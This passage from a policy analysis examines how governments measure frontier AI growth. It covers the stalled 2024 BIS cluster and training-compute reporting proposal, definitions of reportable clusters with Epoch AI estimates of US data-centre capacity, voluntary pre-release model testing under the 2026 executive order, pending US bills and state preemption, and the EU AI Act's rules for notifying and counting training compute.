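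No final rule or notice of withdrawal is known. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, still labels the rule as proposed and not enacted, although the archive collected its text in November 2024. It is unclear whether the rule is still listed in the 2026 agenda. BIS appears to have abandoned the proposal in practice without formally withdrawing it.

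Two decisions about AI chip export rules are easily confused with the fate of the proposal for quarterly reports, but neither affected it. The first concerned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted chip sales around the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule and stopped enforcing it, but had not formally removed it from the regulations when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) appeared. The second concerned a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. Commerce withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The September 2025 agenda had a separate entry for rescinding the Diffusion Rule and did not label the reporting rule as a rescission.

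BIS could collect much of the same information without reviving the proposal. In August 2025 it sought to renew its general authorization for industry surveys, which it had intended to use for the quarterly reports. The Federal Register notice still describes responses as mandatory, and cites the Defense Production Act and two older executive orders that Trump's revocation did not affect. But another one-off survey would not give BIS the fixed reporting dates and continuing record of companies' plans that the 2024 proposal would have provided.

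## What cluster reports could reveal about a country's computing power

Besides following growth from quarter to quarter, officials could try to work out how much AI computing power the country has by adding up companies' reports on their clusters. This is hard, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as one cluster.

### Two definitions of a large cluster

The 2023 order's interim definition, printed in the Federal Register, covered any set of machines in a single data centre that was linked by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The links could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B and B connected to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

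In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS kept the 10^20 figure but raised the networking speed to more than 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition. It also told companies to measure performance "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the speed that Nvidia normally advertises. BIS did not explain any of these changes.

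The differences between the order's definition and the proposal's could have greatly changed the results. Suppose a company has two campuses, each capable of 8 × 10^19 operations per second, with a very fast link between them. It would have nothing to report under the order, but under the proposal it would arguably have one cluster of 1.6 × 10^20. The proposal's higher networking speed has the opposite effect because it excludes clusters with slower links. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of upgrading a cluster's network at about 10–20% of the total, so an owner could turn an exempt cluster into a reportable one fairly cheaply. An agency that switched from the order's definition to the proposal's would have a break in its data series.

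The order also left "single datacenter" undefined. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* considered counting chips within one building, on one campus, within a few miles, or at any distance, and chose the campus. Epoch AI's current database groups buildings up to about 10 km apart if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A company that read the order as meaning one building could split a large campus into several clusters, some of them too small to report.

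### How many chips the threshold represents

Nvidia's H100 was the most common chip in large American clusters when BIS wrote the proposal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* rates a cluster of 24,576 H100s at 2.43 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 9.9 × 10^14 per chip. That is for numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives the H100 a speed of 1.979 × 10^15 at 8 bits. Dividing 10^20 by the speed of one chip gives the size of the smallest reportable cluster:

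| Chip and method of counting | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| Google TPUv7, 8-bit | 4.6 × 10^15 | 22,000 |

The last row uses a chip that Google was installing in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed.

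The three H100 rows describe the same chip, but their thresholds differ by up to a factor of four. BIS's proposal would have eliminated the 25,300 figure by excluding sparsity, but neither document specifies a number format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format, and "for training AI" limits the choice to formats that developers use in training. Developers mostly trained with 16-bit numbers in the early 2020s, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit ones. This change could have made a cluster of 70,000 H100s reportable even if its owner added no chips.

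A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, so the two thresholds match only for runs of about that length. A company that trained for 90 days could reach 10^26 with a third of the hardware, about 16,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

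### American sites above the threshold, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI publishes dated estimates of individual data centres' capacity, based on cooling equipment visible in satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. It expresses capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the site's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. The threshold is about 50,500 H100e, or about 101,000 for a company that counts 16-bit operations.

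The next table applies both versions to the American sites in Epoch AI's data. The June 2024 entry comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

| Date | US sites above 50,500 H100e | Their combined capacity | Share of estimated US total | US sites above 101,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | None known | – | – | None known |
| End of 2024 | 5 | 0.36 million H100e | 4–8% | None clearly |
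| 31 March 2026 | 22 | 4.3 million H100e | About 28% | 13 |

The shares are rough because nobody publishes a direct measurement of the American total. The calculation for the end of 2024 starts from the 850,000 H100e that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in the United States by March 2025. The paper estimates that the true figure was five to ten times higher. The calculation for 2026 starts from Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If three-quarters of that was in the United States, as in the 2025 dataset, the country had about 15 million.

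A cluster above the threshold may have existed in June 2024 even though none was known. The largest in the dataset then was Meta's, with 24,576 H100s, which at 8-bit precision reached about half the threshold. But the dataset included less than 4% of Google's own chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI later estimated that Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s by August. Google may well have crossed the threshold before outsiders could tell.

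The uncertainty about number formats mattered most in September 2024, when BIS made its estimate of zero to 15 companies. Earlier that month xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had brought its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis up to about 100,000 H100s. That is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is 1% below the threshold, but almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Nobody outside BIS knows how it arrived at its range, but a lower bound of zero makes more sense if the agency had not settled which number format to use.

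By March 2026 the choice of format had much less effect on total capacity. Counting 16-bit operations would have removed nine of the 22 sites but only about 16% of their combined capacity, because the largest sites held most of the chips. By the end of May the number of sites above 50,500 H100e had risen to 29, with a combined capacity of 6.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's opening dates can be wrong by several months, so this increase is weak evidence that growth suddenly accelerated.

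By December 2026, the largest sites were far above the threshold. Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, 29 times the 8-bit threshold. At 40% utilization, it could do 10^26 operations in about a day.

A count of sites only approximates a count of clusters. Epoch AI warns that an owner may not run all of a site's chips as one training cluster, even if a network connects them. A site above the threshold might contain several smaller clusters that the order did not cover.

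In another respect, the table probably understates what companies would have had to report. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the database generally includes American sites only if they will eventually have about 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI trains and runs models, 824 megawatts supported 1.019 million H100e in December 2026. At that efficiency, a cluster of 50,500 H100e needs only about 41 megawatts. Many clusters may be large enough to report but too small for Epoch AI's researchers to look for, and a legal duty would add most to public data by covering these clusters.

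### From separate reports to a national total

Even with perfect compliance, the sum of all cluster reports would differ from the country's total computing power, most obviously because clusters below the threshold would go unreported. Lowering the threshold would capture more of them, but would also require universities and small cloud companies to report. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that governments could ask companies for the total extent of their infrastructure as well as the performance of their largest systems.

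That single extra figure would reveal a lot because a few companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's total. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. The five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 22 American sites above the threshold in March 2026 held about 21% of the world's capacity. Officials would learn more about the national stock from five company totals, broken down by chip type and country, than from 22 cluster reports.

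The breakdown by country is necessary because American companies own machines abroad. Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia reached about 84,000 H100e in April 2026, which exceeds the 8-bit threshold. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is to use chips that belong to the Emirati company G42. A count by owner could include Oracle's machines in the American total but would leave out G42's, although an American developer depends on them. Counts by location and by control are both valid, since a government planning its electricity grid needs to know what is on its territory, while one worried about industrial competition may care more about who controls the chips. The order already asked for each cluster's location, but officials would also need to know the owner's parent company and the main users to calculate both totals.

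The choice also affects comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* placed about 15% of the computing power in its dataset in China as of March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of that year, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that China's share fell over those nine months.

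Double counting could be a larger problem than any of these. The order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, which could describe several companies at a single data centre today. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe develops the site. If owner and user both reported these two sites, the total for the five largest American data centres in December 2026 would rise from 4.9 million H100e to 6.7 million. A cluster could also go unreported if each company assumed that the other would report it.

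Both sides of these arrangements are worth knowing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% confidence interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
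| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware, so a register of owners would largely omit two of the three largest users. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because only Google and Meta know how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. To use both kinds of report without counting machines twice, an agency would need to give each cluster an identification number and have every company state which clusters it owns, operates or rents, and how much of each. Epoch AI's older table of clusters already has separate columns for owner and users, along with the type and number of chips, power capacity, the date the cluster began operating, and whether the entry is a single cluster.

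Training a model across several sites does not affect the national total, as long as companies count each machine once. It does affect the size of the largest cluster, which officials might use to judge how big the next training run could be. According to the 2025 paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's more recent notes, clusters that span several campuses are uncommon, and companies have demonstrated them only below the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two accounts. The 2025 paper projects that the leading cluster would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 on current trends, so companies will have more reason to combine sites if electricity becomes scarce enough.

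The order's condition about a single data centre would have hidden these arrangements. The proposal might have revealed them, but it could have hidden where the machines were by merging several sites into one entry. A better report would list each site separately, the speed of the links between sites, and which sites the company has used together for a training run. Officials could then add up the sites to get the national total and group them to estimate the largest possible run.

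### Capacity and actual use

Both definitions measure theoretical maximum performance, which is easy to calculate and check but can be much higher than the performance an owner gets from its chips in practice. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Training is only part of this use. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving users. Research and development had received a larger share in 2024.

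The gap is especially wide for the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. Anyone who assumed that a company would use its whole cluster to train one model would have overestimated the model's training compute by about a factor of ten.

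The computing performance needed for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and that of the largest company-owned clusters by 3.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cluster reports would therefore have been a decent guide to how fast training was growing in those years, but a poor guide to its level. They could become a worse guide to growth if companies devote a larger share of their chips to serving customers. It would help if companies also reported how many chip-hours they used each quarter for training, other research and serving customers, but they would probably resist because this would reveal a good deal about their strategy and costs.

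Operations per second can also misrepresent how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, has about one-seventh of the H100's raw computing speed but runs finished models about as well on some tasks, because it moves data to and from memory quickly. A national total in operations per second would make a stock of H20s look much weaker than it is for those tasks. If reports gave the number and model of chips instead, anyone could look up their memory speed. This would also end the argument about number formats, because officials could do the conversion themselves and apply new methods to old reports.

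### A more precise growth rate

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. It based this estimate on only ten record-holding sizes. For these sites, it expects its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values 80% of the time, and its dates to be within three months. When it varied the data at random to reflect such errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Over three years, that range would mean anything from 12-fold to 133-fold growth.

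A data-centre owner knows how many chips it has switched on and when. Mandatory reports of those two facts could remove most of this measurement error, which may be the most valuable thing cluster reporting could offer a forecaster. Forecasts would still be uncertain because there are so few record-holders.

Accurate reports would also show uneven growth. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to become much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when much bigger sites in Iowa and Louisiana would start catching up with the trend. An official series might show almost no growth in the size of the largest data centre for a year, then a very large jump. Outsiders can see much of that construction in satellite images and permits, which let Epoch AI track planned sites two to three years ahead, whereas BIS's proposal asked companies for only six months of plans.

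## What the US federal government has received since 2025

After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, no federal rule required developers to report their training compute, clusters or plans. BIS still learns about some hardware through its licensing of chip exports. A November 2026 rule extended that licensing to data centres that supply Chinese companies. For most other information, the government relies on what companies agree to provide, which has mainly been access to their models before release.

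### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

This access began under Biden, when the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the Center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By October it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

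The Center's staff test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do even when the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

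The Center's evaluations are probably better evidence about dangerous capabilities than the January 2024 survey, because the Center runs its own tests, while the survey relied on companies to report their own red-team results. If all 40 evaluations took place after the first agreements, the Center averaged about two a month.

NIST's announcement doesn't mention data on training compute, cluster size or planned training runs. It lists "information-sharing" among the purposes of the agreements, so companies may have given officials such data informally. But there is no sign that the five companies have to supply it regularly.

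Test results could form their own trend series if the Center gave every new model the same test. One candidate is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed with the Center. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score of 67% by about four points in either direction, so a ten-point rise in the best score next year would probably reflect real improvement, though only in chemistry. The test would lose its value as scores neared 100%.

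### The June 2026 executive order

In May 2026 The Information reported on a planned executive order under which developers would voluntarily tell the government about upcoming releases and share the models up to 90 days in advance. Trump declined to sign that version because of concerns that it would stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days but was otherwise much the same, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

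The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

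The order includes no request for compute or cluster figures, or for a schedule of future training runs. A company that asks about an unfinished model reveals that the model exists, but it can choose when to ask. Access to a finished model gives much less warning than the six months of plans in BIS's 2024 proposal. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by only about 14% in 30 days, so the extra notice would hardly improve a forecast, though it may help officials secure computer networks.

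The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Because the assessment is classified, if the number of covered models doubled in a year, outsiders could not tell whether models had improved or the NSA had lowered its threshold.

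The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Officials discussed it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are no known public figures on how many models companies have submitted under it, or on the results.

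Companies may find it hard to refuse. Forlini writes that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before making them available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. Such pressure probably increases participation, but it does not standardize what companies hand over.

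Biden's order was more useful than the 2026 order for measuring AI growth because it covered training plans and the computing power of clusters. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the 2026 order more far-reaching than Biden's, which did not ask developers to share the models themselves (Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*), and that may be true of oversight. The White House task force's October 2026 instruction to disclose incidents does not replace the data on training plans and computing power, because the number of incidents depends on how widely people use AI and how well companies detect failures, as well as on the models.

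### Bills that would restore a duty

Several members of Congress have proposed mandatory reporting or testing, but none of the four main bills is known to have passed a committee vote.

| Bill | Date | What companies would have to provide | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | September 2025 | Participation in Energy Department testing | At least $1 million a day |
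| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | July 2026 | Registration, model weights and runtime details | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | July 2026 | Risk assessments, incident reports and company details | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most reporting duties |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Schatz and Warner) | September 2026 | Fields not known | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

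The most detailed of these is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This would settle whether a company should add successive stages of training together, which BIS left open in 2024.

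The bill uses compute to determine which companies it covers but would not require them to report it. The public report on each new model would include its release date, languages, output types, intended use and restrictions, along with risk assessments and their results. Incident reports, due within 72 hours, would give the date and explain why the event qualified. Large developers would send Commerce "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" every three months or on another agreed schedule. They would also register their names, addresses, owners and contacts.

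Commerce would publish a list of registered developers. To count as "large", a developer must pass the compute threshold and spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the list would show which companies had passed both thresholds, but not by how much. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and raising it might take companies off the list.

The bill offers one way to get better data. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices at least every six months. After each assessment, the developer would send Commerce a report that includes "such additional information as the Under Secretary may require by regulation". The Under Secretary could use that clause to require training compute figures in a standard format twice a year. The bill already uses compute to determine which models are risky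 enough to cover, which would help answer a company that objected that the figure had little to do with its safety practices.

Warner's July bill would provide different evidence. It defines frontier models by the risks their abilities pose, not by compute (U.S. Senate, 2026). Developers would have to register these models and give the NSA their weights and runtime details at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July (PolicySoup, *S. 5061 (119th)*, 2026).

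The NSA could count a model's parameters from its weights, but it would also need the number of training tokens to estimate training compute. Under the six-times rule, a model that used all of its 10^12 parameters on every token would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^26 on 50 trillion. The agency would have to ask the developer about the data and any training after the first phase.

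The Schatz and Warner bill of 24 September would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a little-known news site. Mills does not list any figures companies would have to report, so it is unclear whether the bill would restore anything like the 2024 survey.

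Senator Josh Hawley's bill relies on testing. It would require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's much broader bill also includes an "obligation to participate" in an advanced AI evaluation program. In June 2026, a House Republican proposed a narrower duty to report serious safety failures and security breaches (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026).

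### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government does not require frontier AI developers to report, so state laws are the main source of compulsory reports in the United States. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override those laws. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were seeking support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump then tried to stop states from regulating AI through an executive order, which six senators have proposed repealing (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, 2026).

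In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft. It would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

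Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no three-year limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The word "new" might protect laws already in force, but the ban on enforcement suggests it would not. If those laws could no longer be enforced, the data could also have a temporary gap, because Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

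The ban on state disclosure rules applies only to information connected with catastrophic risk. A state could arguably still demand compute or data-centre figures for planning its electricity supply.

None of these bills had become law by late October 2026, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law. A month later, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

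### Voluntary access as a measure of growth

Voluntary access does better on verification than on the other five tests for a reporting duty. Officials can examine the model directly, so they depend less on a developer's description of it than BIS did in 2024. They still have to trust that the developer has given them its most capable version.

Coverage is good among the largest American developers but incomplete. Meta, one of the five largest users of computing power in Epoch AI's estimates, was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May 2026, although it attended the August meeting. Gaps in a voluntary sample are also harder to interpret, because a company that is missing may have the most advanced model. If a company is missing from a threshold-based register, its models must be below the threshold, provided that everyone is obeying the law.

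Test results could reveal progress that compute figures miss, such as gains from better training methods, but they are a poor guide to how much hardware produced those gains. They also arrive irregularly, since most depend on when a company has a model to release. To measure a trend, the Center would have to keep running some old tests alongside new ones. Outsiders would benefit only if the Center published the scores, and so far they have seen little beyond occasional results such as DualChem's.

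The arrangement is also fragile. The Center had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and its new director had replaced one who lasted four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic kept its testing agreement during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests such agreements can survive some conflict. But if the leading developer withdrew, the best score in the Center's records could stop rising even as AI kept improving.

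## EU notification of models with systemic risk

The AI Act requires any developer that puts a very large model on the EU market to notify the European Commission, whether its headquarters are in the United States, China or Europe. American developers can withdraw from voluntary testing agreements, but not from this duty while they sell such models in the EU. The reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the main American duties, so the Commission should also be notified of models some way below the frontier.

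### The threshold and the two-week deadline

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Comparing capabilities directly is difficult, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a systemic-risk model, usually the developer that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. These duties apply even if the model is open source.

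Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended many parts of the Act in July 2026, left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 52* page has the current text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for a company to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts, since it has to reserve chips long before a large run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the company has to keep track of its compute and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold or looks set to.

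Suppose a company decides on 10 January to train a model using 8 × 10^25 FLOP, begins training in March and releases the model in September. Its notice is due by 24 January, about eight months before the release. According to a recital to the Act, reprinted with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, notices help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, to anticipate new models. The recital describes this as especially important for open-source models, since regulators can do much less once anyone can download the model.

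### What a notice contains

Article 52 requires only "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". A company could arguably comply by stating that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which would be nearly useless for measuring growth.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company should also report its estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. BIS's proposed quarterly notice required neither. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that left out the number would be taking a risk.

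A bigger problem for a trend series is that the number may be the compute a company planned to use, not what it actually used. The guidelines' instructions on notices do not include sending a final figure when training ends. If the company in the example stopped its run early, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its notice would still give 8 × 10^25. The Commission could find the final figure in the model's technical documentation, but it would have to request that documentation.

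A notice also does not have to give the training dates, the number of chips or their location. A company may still disclose some of this when it explains its calculation, particularly if it used its hardware records.

### What counts as training compute

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally means all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions:

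| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating artificial training data that the public cannot access | Generating artificial data that the public can access |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate (distillation) |
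| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during later training |
| | Research that only teaches the staff something, and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The annex on calculation does not name reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The general rule seems to include the compute spent on those attempts, and leaving it out could greatly reduce the reported total for a reasoning model.

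The exception for distillation is the most likely to hide growth. A company could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and then 8 × 10^24 to train a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model might be very capable, but its own training compute is below the threshold. The parent's notification could still cover it if the Commission considered the two to be versions of one model, but the guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make this hard to judge.

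All operations count equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved. This settles a question that BIS left open for clusters. The drawback is that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double a developer's reported compute without any new hardware.

### Calculating the total from hardware

A company can work out its compute from the hardware it used:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

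Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. If the number of chips changes during training, the company does the calculation for each period and adds up the results.

One example in the European Commission's guidelines is an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission takes the peak speed to be 3 × 10^14 operations per second and assumes 50% utilization:

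(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At the same speed and utilization, a company would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 18.5 million chip-hours, or 77 days on 10,000 chips.

The chip-hours in this example come from the developer, but the utilization is a guess. If the chips had reached 35% of their peak, the result would be 30% lower. A developer can measure its own utilization, which gives it an advantage over anyone estimating from outside.

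### Calculating the total from the model's design

The other method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In general, a company multiplies the number of full passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. For some large language models, this simplifies to six operations per parameter per token.

The guidelines apply this rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

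6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission chose small models for its examples because it also uses them to justify a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just enough to require a notice.

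The short formula is only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of theirs. For example, if a model with a trillion parameters uses 100 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, counting only the parameters in use gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give ten times as much, so a company with such a model should count the operations in each pass instead of using the formula.

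### The permitted error

Companies must document their assumptions, but may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Erben and colleagues had suggested asking for both calculations. Their study was one of six expert reports that the European Commission (2025) drew on for its guidelines, but the guidelines require only one calculation.

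A 30% error hardly matters for a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is far above the threshold, but it matters more for models close to the threshold. A company that estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP could in good faith send no notice even though the true total was 1.17 × 10^25.

Errors in the notices distort a growth rate less when the series is longer. If the largest model's compute grew fivefold in a year, two notices with the maximum permitted errors in opposite directions could show growth as low as 2.7-fold or as high as 9.3-fold. Over three years of growth at that pace, the same two errors would give an annual rate of 4.1-fold or 6.1-fold. These are the extreme cases. A company that used the same method each time would probably make similar errors, which largely cancel out when one figure is divided by the other.

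### When another company modifies a model

A second company may take a finished model and train it further, for example to specialize it in medicine or law. Under the European Commission's rough test, that company becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

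If the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. A modified version of a systemic-risk model that passes the test is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the second company must send its own notice.

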